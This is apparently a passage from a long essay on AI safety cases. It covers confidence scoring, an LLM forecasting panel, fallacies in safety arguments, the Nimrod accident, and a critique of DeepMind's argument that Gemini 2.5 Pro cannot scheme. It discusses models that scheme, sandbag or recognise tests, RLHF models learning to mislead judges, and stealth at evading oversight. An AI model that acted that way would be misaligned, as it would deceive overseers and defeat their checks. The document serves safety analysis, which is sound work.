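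They mistakenly say the sum of the doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. It is exact only when no two of the doubts can be true at once. For independent doubts, the product is exact. The difference hardly matters when the doubts are tiny, which is why both methods gave 99.3%.

The low results come partly from the methods. Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough author, who writes down more claims, will usually get a lower score. In their example, deleting the four side-claims would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.43, although the company would be no quicker to detect an attack. Assurance 2.0 lets experts adjust the results by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make it harder to compare assessments.

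### A panel of 50 language models

Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify a source for the figures in the table. Barrett and colleagues looked at the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. They had neither the time nor the contacts to recruit human experts, so they used copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

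1. They set up 50 copies and gave each one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist.
2. Each copy estimated the probability of an event.
3. The copies saw a summary of the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points.
4. The final answer was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

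Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the experiment. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. When the copies disagreed more, they tended to be wrong more often, although that result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

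Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have incentives not to shut their systems down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the concern that a model might scheme and get around the extra training meant to bring out its abilities. The answers varied little over ten runs of the procedure.

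One reason given for using a panel of 50 copies of one model is that other people can repeat the process. That is an advantage over asking a committee, but it doesn't make the panel's answers accurate. The copies have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The calibration result is also less impressive than it sounds. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the average rate for every question, which would be useless. The weighting is odd too, since a copy that changed its answer for a good reason would count for less than one that kept its answer regardless.

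Barrett and colleagues present this as preliminary and expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI. Newer models would probably forecast better. But nobody has tested the panel on questions like the eight defeaters, and accurate forecasts about elections or company news may not mean it would be accurate on these.

### Which defeater to investigate first

A developer can choose the order in which it investigates defeaters. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking them by four factors:

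- whether the defeater threatens the logical soundness of the argument
- how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if someone refuted the defeater
- how likely the defeater is to hold
- how much effort it would take to find out.

Threats to soundness come first. Next are defeaters that would force large changes to the system or the argument, because such changes could make other work useless. The developer then ranks the rest with a score. If all the factors have equal weight, the score is:

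(probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence if refuted) / effort

One defeater of the seven-day claim is that past attacks of new types went undetected for many weeks. It scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or about 1.38. Another is that staff under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. It scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The developer should look into detection first because it has the higher score.

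The formula is flawed because it adds the probability to the gain in confidence, so a defeater that makes no difference can still rank first. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that one date in the safety case is wrong. The date affects nothing, and checking it would take an effort of 0.1. This defeater scores 9.5, far above the doubt about detection. Multiplying the probability by the gain would rank it last. Barrett and colleagues note that the probabilities in their example are about ten times larger than the gains, and advise developers to test how much their choice of weights affects the ranking.

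Defeaters may also depend on each other. One investigation might settle two of them, or a change made to address one might make another irrelevant. The score ignores these dependencies, so a developer should use it only as a starting point for discussing priorities.

### The case against numbers

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) is the best-known critique of attempts to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway repeated the calculations for twelve published techniques and found that the techniques could give implausible results in some cases. They also found that supporters rarely tested their techniques with controlled experiments or historical studies, and that most gave a single example in which the answer looked reasonable. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies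 on them to decide whether to put a critical system into use.

One plausible answer is poor evidence that a technique works, because a bad technique will often give plausible answers too, especially on an example its inventor chose. Similarly, one failed test can be poor evidence that a model is incapable, because a capable model might also fail it.

Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods as well. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen viewed these methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

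Bloomfield and Rushby think the criticism doesn't apply to their own method. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, they apply probabilities only to cases that people have already judged sound. They recommend using probabilities mainly for less critical systems, where a developer can save effort by accepting lower confidence, and for assessing residual doubts. They have since proposed a new method, which treats sub-claims differently depending on whether they are independent, dependent or diverse. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they say that the counterexamples don't affect this new method.

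Even if the mathematics is sound, a technique can avoid every known counterexample and still mislead the people who use it. Graydon and Holloway asked for experiments and historical studies, and a mathematical argument doesn't provide either. One useful study would take old safety cases, half of them for systems that later failed, and check whether the technique gives lower scores to the cases for the failed systems.

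Barrett and colleagues had hoped for a number that would tell developers when they could stop working on a safety case, but came to agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are useful for comparing arguments and asking "what if?", not as absolute measures of confidence. They suspect that a completed version of the cyber case could easily score zero. They think a more realistic aim is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully people have tried to reduce them.

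Barrett and colleagues suggest two ways to get better numbers. An author could support a claim with several different arguments, so that it survives if one of them fails. The author could also put a probability into the claim itself, by limiting the chance of large losses instead of denying any risk. The probability in the claim is then separate from the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict a sunny day, and past records may show how reliable the forecaster is, for example that such predictions are right 95% of the time.

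Some doubts cannot be quantified. In the cyber case, one residual doubt is whether monitoring would notice a type of attack that nobody has seen before. Assessing that risk would require estimating the harm from an unknown attack, and the developer proposed monitoring because it could not make that estimate. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to come up with other AI risks. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm that nobody predicted.

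One recommendation is to give executives a diagram that separately rates the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. This is better than one overall figure because readers can see when a well-built argument rests on weak evidence. Another is for developers to state the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people tend to accept more risk when they hear "90% chance of no harm" than when they hear "10% chance of harm".

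The critics are right about overall scores, but they have not shown that numbers are useless. The most useful numbers in a safety case usually measure something specific, such as how often a capable model fails a particular test, because someone can check them. A reader who finds a single confidence figure for the whole case should ask for the estimates behind it. If the developer can't provide them, the figure is no more informative than the statement "we are confident".

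### Are behavioural tests enough?

Most of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. Safety engineers doubt that tests alone can support a very strong claim. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence from tests alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years with one aircraft.

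Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that tests can still contribute to strong assurance if engineers combine them with evidence about the design. Suppose reviewers have studied how a simple shutdown device works and are 90% sure that it has no serious fault. The device then passes 3,000 tests. If a serious fault would cause a failure about once in 1,000 uses, the reviewers can now be more than 99% sure that there isn't one. If it would cause a failure only once in 10 million uses, the tests add almost nothing, but the reviewers can still be 90% sure that the device has no serious fault, however many times it is used. Without the design evidence, 3,000 passed tests would give them very little reason to expect the next 10 million uses to succeed.

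Even that 90% is hard to reach for a language model. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but the training produces the behaviour, and nobody can read the finished network like a circuit diagram. Strong assurance normally requires an almost complete understanding of a component, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think is infeasible for such a model. They would rather aim for safe use of AI than for safe AI, by placing less trust in the model and surrounding it with simpler systems that can stop it from doing harm.

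Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the whole development process. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, they start with the training data, which can teach the model about weapons. The data set is too large for a developer to remove every relevant document, so the developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards, then records the remaining risk and who accepted it. In their example safety case, each hazard has separate evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

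Defenders of test-based cases focus on the decision a company has to make, which is usually whether to release a finished model. Clymer and colleagues chose this focus deliberately, though they note that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. The best argument for relying on tests is that they examine the model itself. Careful engineering is good evidence that an aircraft is safe because engineers know how design choices affect how it flies. AI developers know much less about how their choices affect a model's behaviour, so two careful teams could follow the same process and get models that behave differently.

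Evidence about a model's development also often depends on tests. Feakins and colleagues mention a training technique that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported had reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They got both figures by testing models. If a model behaved well because it recognised the tests, the evidence about training and the evidence from the final evaluation would be wrong for the same reason, so together they would provide much less than twice the support of either one alone.

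There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mix of records from tests and from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

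These findings remove one reason for dismissing the possibility of sandbagging, which is that a model couldn't tell when to do it. They do not show that any particular inability argument is wrong, because a model that recognises a test may try harder rather than sandbag, as a student who knows she is sitting an exam usually does.

The findings weaken trustworthiness arguments more than inability arguments. A capable model would have to recognise the test and hide what it can do to make an inability argument fail, whereas a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched would pass a trustworthiness test just by doing what the test rewards. Inability arguments are also less likely to need billions of trials, because they concern what a model can do at its best rather than how often something goes wrong. If a model fails even easy versions of a task after skilled people have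 trained it to succeed, a modest number of tests may be enough to show that it can't do the hard version.

Behavioural tests can therefore support a claim that a model can't do something when it falls well short and the evaluators have tried hard to draw out its abilities. They can't support a strong claim of trustworthiness on their own. Feakins and colleagues are right to ask for evidence from development, but a developer should choose evidence that doesn't depend on the same tests, such as records showing that it removed nearly all the relevant documents from the training data. Those records could be wrong if the filter missed something, but not because the model recognised a test.

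## How a weak argument persuades

Readers often accept safety arguments that don't support their conclusions. Sometimes the error is hard to spot, and sometimes nobody looks for one because everyone involved already believes the system is safe.

### Fallacies in three safety arguments

A fallacy is a common kind of bad reasoning that can easily pass for good reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for fallacies in three published arguments. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, then agreed on which of their objections were fallacies. They settled on 29 in the argument for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, 14 in the argument for running Europe's air traffic control as a single system, and two in the argument for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

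The most common error was supporting a claim with statements that had little to do with it. For example, the argument about aircraft spacing included the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four reasons for this claim were only that somebody had specified some aspect of the training, which doesn't show that the specification was any good. A reader who checks the four reasons one at a time may find them all true and all about training, and not notice that only one supports the claim. An AI developer could make the same mistake by claiming that its staff can recognise sabotage by an AI agent because the developer has written a training manual, fixed the length of the course and hired instructors.

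Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies, drawing on five general lists by other writers. Six kinds of error seem especially likely in AI safety cases. The AI examples are invented.

- Shifting meaning (equivocation). A developer shows that its staff "review" everything an agent does, meaning that a program logs each action and staff can look at the log. Later in the argument, it relies on a person having read every action.
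- Arguing from ignorance. A developer writes, "We know of no case in which the model deceived a user," but nobody has looked for one. Like a red team's failure to find a bypass, the statement is only as good as the search behind it.
- Hasty generalisation. A model refuses 300 dangerous requests, each a single question in English, and the developer concludes that it will refuse them in any language and in the middle of a task that lasts all day. Greenwell and colleagues found four hasty generalisations but left the term off their final list because it covers most of the other fallacies. They listed small samples and unrepresentative samples instead.
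- Ignoring counter-evidence. A developer cites three tests that the model failed as evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill. It leaves out a fourth test, run by another team in the same company, which the model passed.
- Appeal to consensus. "Every leading developer uses this test, and experts consider it sufficient." The developers could all be making the same mistake, and the reader doesn't know who the experts are or what they think the test is sufficient for. The list has no entry under this name, but it includes appeals to common practice and to anonymous authority.
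- Fallacious composition. A developer tests an agent on its own, finds it safe, and concludes that 50 copies working together will be safe too. The argument about air traffic control had this flaw. It went through Europe region by region and never considered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

Expert opinion has some value, and Greenwell and colleagues suggest a way to make it easier to check. The argument about waste relied on a panel of experts to choose which scenarios to study. Greenwell and colleagues advised mentioning some of the scenarios the panel had rejected and explaining why. An AI developer whose experts choose which threats to test for could do the same.

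Greenwell and colleagues concluded that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments, but they studied only three documents. They chose those three from the eight they found because people without specialist knowledge could follow them, and two of the three were preliminary. They judged only the reasoning, so their findings don't show that the airspace was dangerous. Fallacies aren't always clear-cut. One reviewer reported an appeal to ignorance in the argument about waste, but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was fine.

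The list of errors to look for in a text deliberately omits wishful thinking, since hardly anyone would write in a safety case that a system is safe because they want it to be. That is a good reason to omit it. But wishful thinking can also affect what evidence people look for when they write a safety case and how carefully they check it, and a reader won't find that in the text.

### The Nimrod safety case

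On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when leaking fuel reached a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had written the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork.

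Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave also described the work as "archaeological". BAE Systems gathered old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe when it should have been looking for ways the aircraft might be unsafe. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Anyone who had asked how many hazards were still unresolved would have learned that the argument couldn't support its conclusion. But Haddon-Cave found that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, had asked intelligent questions.

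If a fleet has flown for 30 years without a particular kind of accident, that is some evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it sounds. With 95% confidence, the record alone shows only that the chance of such an accident in any one year is below about one in ten. The record is weaker still if the aircraft has changed. Engineers added the Nimrod's refuelling equipment and part of its hot-air ducting after it entered service, so its earliest years of flying were little evidence of how the two would work together. Likewise, an AI developer's year without incidents is weaker evidence of safety if the developer has just given its model new tools.

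The safety case was one of several things that went wrong. In *Piper 25*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave also mentioned reorganisation and budget cuts at the ministry, and a failure of leadership, culture and priorities. He still saw value in safety cases, and thought that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, which included a new approach to safety cases.

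### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, concluded from the Nimrod accident that something is wrong with safety cases themselves. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always make a case that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove that it is safe will focus on supporting evidence and interpret unclear evidence in the system's favour.

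A weak argument can persuade without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each test of it has a 30% chance of giving a reassuring result. The developer runs 20 tests and gets six reassuring results. It drops the other 14, each for a plausible reason, such as a confusing question or an overly strict marker. If a safe model would give a reassuring result 95% of the time, each of the six has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of safety. If the tests are independent, the six together have a ratio of about 1,000. Yet the full set of 20 results would be overwhelming evidence that the model is dangerous. To notice the problem, a reader would need to ask how many tests the developer ran and why it left some out.

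Leveson proposes that engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe, instead of certifying it on the basis of an argument that it is safe. In her method, engineers model everything that controls the system, including people and software, and then work out how each control could fail to prevent an accident, even when every component works as intended. She reports that an outside team used this method on an American missile defence system and found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months.

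The result is impressive, although it comes from the method's inventor and doesn't compare the method with a well-made safety case. Leveson also overstates what the Nimrod accident shows. According to her slides, the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. But Haddon-Cave blamed a bad safety case, along with the people and organisations behind it, and thought a good one would have saved the aircraft.

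Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a problem. Peter Wilkinson regulated offshore oil for the British government in the 1990s and helped develop its safety case rules. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he replies that confirmation bias is why a regulator has to challenge safety cases rigorously, and complains that Leveson pays too little attention to this. He also says she gives no source for her claim that accident rates are much higher in some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil. He wishes she had quoted more from a 2003 review of British experience, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

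Wilkinson's answer works only if a regulator can reject a safety case, and AI developers mostly don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. A regulator may also be prone to confirmation bias. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae restated Leveson's worry that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. His example became weaker after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 and investigators criticised a similar system of delegated approval, although conflicts of interest were a bigger concern there than confirmation bias.

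Some engineers who write safety cases think that the evidence protects them from confirmation bias. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, admits setting out to argue that a system is safe, but points out that an author can claim only what the evidence supports. In a safety case about train doors, the evidence overturned White's initial belief that the system was safe. This example shows that an author can overcome the bias, but not how often authors do. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is much more pessimistic, and cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without the bias.

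Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticism as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the system. But they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so the useful comparison is between safety cases and the alternatives. An engineer who checks a system against a list of rules can also be biased towards passing it.

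Leveson is right about the bias, and developers can adopt her remedy without giving up safety cases. A developer can have one team try to show that the system is unsafe and require the people who wrote the safety case to answer everything that team finds. The team may exaggerate the dangers, since it is biased too, but a false alarm about a powerful model usually does less harm than a missed danger. A reviewer can go further and build a full counter-case.

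### Diagrams, equations and numbers

Safety engineers disagree about how best to present an argument, and Graydon's reviews of formal notation and confidence calculations found very little experimental evidence to settle the matter. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies in safety arguments with or without the taxonomy, but they published their 2006 paper before they had any results.

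Their study of three arguments provides some accidental evidence about diagrams. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in nine pages of Goal Structuring Notation diagrams and 14 in another two-page set, but only two in 22 pages of bulleted text about radioactive waste. Diagrams may make bad steps easier to see, because each claim is drawn directly above its support. Or the argument about waste may have been better, since both reviewers found it the most compelling of the three. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it compared only three arguments, each on a different subject. To find out, researchers would have to write the same flawed argument both ways and give each version to a different group of reviewers.

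Even with the diagrams, the two reviewers found mostly different flaws. In the nine pages about aircraft spacing, the first reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the second flagged 18, but only four were on both lists. All four were instances of one bad inference that appears 15 times in the argument. The first reviewer stopped flagging it after a few instances, while the second flagged every one. Apart from that inference, the first reviewer found 11 fallacies and the second found three, with none in common. With so little overlap, there were probably many more that neither of them found.

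In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Simon Cullen and colleagues studied undergraduates who spent a 12-week seminar drawing diagrams of philosophical arguments. These students improved more than a comparison group on reasoning questions adapted from a law school entrance test. The difference was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect in education. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and the students practised drawing diagrams themselves. A reviewer who only reads a developer's diagram may learn much less from it.

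Equations can make weak work look better. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. He added to one of them a sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense in its new context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, except for those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The experiment didn't test safety cases, but if the same is true of them, a page of probability calculations will most impress the readers who are least able to check it. Those readers may well include some of the executives who decide whether to release a model.

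These results are too limited to justify a rule about presentation. A developer can reasonably use diagrams because they help its staff work, but a reader shouldn't trust an argument more for including a diagram or an equation.

Reviewing is also slow and expensive. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) proposed using software to look for fallacies because manual review requires costly expertise. Software could at least flag every instance of a repeated error, which one of Greenwell's reviewers gave up doing. Language models can now do far more than software could in 2016, but they can also write the arguments that reviewers have to check.

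### Arguments written by AI

A developer can ask a language model to draft a safety case, so it matters how persuasive language models are. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), researchers from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI with expert human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

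A persuasive speaker may be right, so being persuasive isn't the same as being misleading. An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is more worrying on this point. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people approve of. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Some answers were to questions about a long text, and others were computer programs.

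After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about texts 24 percentage points more often than before, and wrong programs 18 points more often. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. They had learned to defend wrong answers about texts by selecting or inventing evidence and by giving consistent arguments for false conclusions. Some of their programs were wrong but passed the simple checks that the judges thought of. Several of these tricks closely resemble the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in arguments written by people.

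These were 2024 models, and current ones may be more or less misleading. Neither study involved safety cases, so applying the results to them is an inference. Reviewers of a safety case usually have more than ten minutes, know the subject better and can ask to see the original records, so they should be harder to mislead. But a safety case can be hundreds of pages long, and there is no answer key for checking the reviewers' conclusions.

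Another plausible inference is that having a model rewrite a safety case until reviewers stop objecting can have an effect similar to that training, because both select for approval. Keeping the earlier drafts and objections would let a later reader check whether the developer fixed each problem or only reworded it.

A well-written document used to be weak evidence of careful work, because writing a clear 200-page argument took weeks of thought. A language model can now produce one in minutes, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Readers can therefore no longer infer much about the quality of an argument from the quality of its writing, and reviewers would do better to spend their time on test records and other evidence that the model didn't write.

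### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects that trying to write a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers in practice", because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. This is Leveson's objection applied to AI. Greenblatt also worries about researchers building tests that would go into a safety case if the results were reassuring but would change nobody's behaviour if they weren't. Such a test can't prevent an unsafe release, even if it is well designed. He would rather have developers collect evidence and report the risks they find, partly because he expects many to go ahead even if they can't make a good safety case.

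Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, has had the opposite experience. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and says working on them has helped him better understand how to reduce AI risks. For example, it led him to think about problems too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur once many people use a model. Greenblatt and Clymer could both be right, because Clymer was thinking about safety cases in general, while a team inside a company may have a release date and managers who want a particular answer. Clymer also prefers reports on risk to full safety cases for now.

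Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described safety cases done badly. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants developers to do. They think he is effectively repeating their own complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

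A good safety case does include a search for danger. But Greenblatt's objection is about how people write safety cases in practice, so describing how they should write them doesn't answer it. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an established aerospace company, an independent adviser and nearly four years of work behind it, and it still became a paperwork exercise. If developers often do safety cases badly, that is a reason to doubt the next one, even if a perfect developer would do better.

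Starting earlier, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, should still reduce the problem. A team that finds a hazard before training begins can change the data or the design, but a team that finds it a week before release has to delay the product or explain the hazard away.

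## A published argument examined: DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme successfully

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The paper concludes that Gemini, whatever its aims, could not cause severe harm by scheming when people used it inside the company. If that is right, DeepMind does not have to show that Gemini's aims are good, which would be much harder.

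The argument depends on two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it is running in. Stealth is its ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
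3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Write H for "Gemini can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "Gemini has the stealth" and A for "Gemini has the awareness". The argument is then:

H implies (S and A)
not-S or not-A
therefore not-H

This argument is valid. If Gemini could cause the harm, it would have both abilities, but according to the second premise, it lacks at least one. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

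### How DeepMind supports the premises

DeepMind supports the stealth half of premise 1 by comparing AI models with employees. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind reasons that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. For the awareness half, DeepMind appeals to expert consensus. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that premise 1 covers the three threats DeepMind considers most important, which are sabotage of code, research and decisions.

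The evidence for premise 2 comes from proxy tasks, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer-support agent and could save time by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it. In one awareness test, the model has to write a long answer although its settings allow only short ones, so it can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests.

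Both premises use the same thresholds, so changing a threshold affects both. If DeepMind replaced "the stealth of the most skilled people" with "the stealth of an ordinary employee", premise 1 would be easier to believe, because DeepMind would only have to show that successful scheming requires ordinary stealth. But premise 2 would be harder to believe, because DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks even that. The outside reviewers suggest lowering the threshold as one way to deal with doubts about premise 1, but doing so would shift some of the doubt to premise 2.

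### A claim wider than its argument

Six people wrote the review, which was published in April 2026. They spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for setting out its argument, including some of its own doubts, more openly than most developers do. They also found important gaps, which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

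One gap is between DeepMind's diagram and its text. The diagram's top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text is mostly about severe harm "via scheming", which leaves out harm a misaligned model might do openly or by mistake. The abstract's wording, "almost certainly incapable", is weaker than "could not". The diagram is about "model X" in "deployment Y", while the test results are for particular models.

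DeepMind apparently meant the wider claim. The reviewers asked about it before they started, and they understood DeepMind to be assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, this is partly a control argument as well as an inability argument, because it relies on people to catch whatever Gemini can't hide. It therefore needs evidence about how good those people are at catching it.

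DeepMind also didn't precisely define important terms, including "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". Another DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that DeepMind still has to say what scale of harm its argument covers. They used their own definition of severe harm, which is a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind is right that a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm people ought to tolerate, but it can, without deciding that, say which harms it has ruled out.

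The missing definition of basic awareness matters more to the argument's logic, because nobody can check whether Gemini falls below an undefined threshold. DeepMind names three parts of situational awareness: knowing facts about language models and how people deploy them, using those facts, and seeking new information. It doesn't say how much of each a model needs to have basic awareness.

"Internal deployment" is just as vague, since it could cover all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

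Several warrants are missing too. For example, DeepMind claims that the stealth tests reflect the ability that real scheming would require. The diagram attaches evidence directly to this claim, with no argument for why it establishes the claim. The same kind of argument was missing between the chatbot's chemistry test score and the claim about expert advice.

### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and Société Générale

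The comparison with employees holds only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders in the past, companies oversee AI models at least as closely as they oversee people, and models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim about people, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph.

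Here too the diagram makes a stronger claim than the text. According to the diagram, people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that were true, a model would have to be stealthier than any employee to cause such harm. The argument requires the version in the text, which makes an exception for the most skilled people.

The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm, and the two they describe in detail were accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

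By the reviewers' definition, CrowdStrike's outage was severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss was not, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold and they mention no deaths or injuries. The CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the claim in the diagram, which allows no exceptions.

The CrowdStrike outage doesn't refute the claim in the text, which is about sabotage, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to do damage or hide anything. The outage does show that a very harmful change can get through a company's ordinary checks, and the reviewers infer that a model would not need exceptional stealth to cause harm on that scale. The inference is reasonable but not strong. Companies approve a great many harmless changes for each one that causes a disaster, and a saboteur would have to know which change would cause one. But a saboteur can also search for a weakness instead of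 hitting one by chance.

The reviewers mention a better example, Société Générale, only in passing. In 2008 the French bank announced a loss of about €4.9 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden enormous unauthorised positions. He acted deliberately under the bank's ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above $1 billion. DeepMind could answer that Kerviel was one of the very skilled people its argument already exempts, but the reviewers don't think his concealment was that skilled. Unless DeepMind says in advance how to recognise the most skilled people, it could give the same answer about anyone who succeeded, and no example could count against the premise.

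The other two parts of the comparison are at least as doubtful, as DeepMind acknowledged. A company might oversee models less closely than it oversees employees because oversight costs money or the models write more code than anyone can read. Models may also act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm, or be so good at something that the people checking their work can't follow it. The reviewers add that many copies of one model can go wrong in the same way at once, which employees rarely do. The comparison with employees is probably the weakest part of DeepMind's argument, and the whole case for setting the stealth threshold so high depends on it.

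### The cited experts on situational awareness

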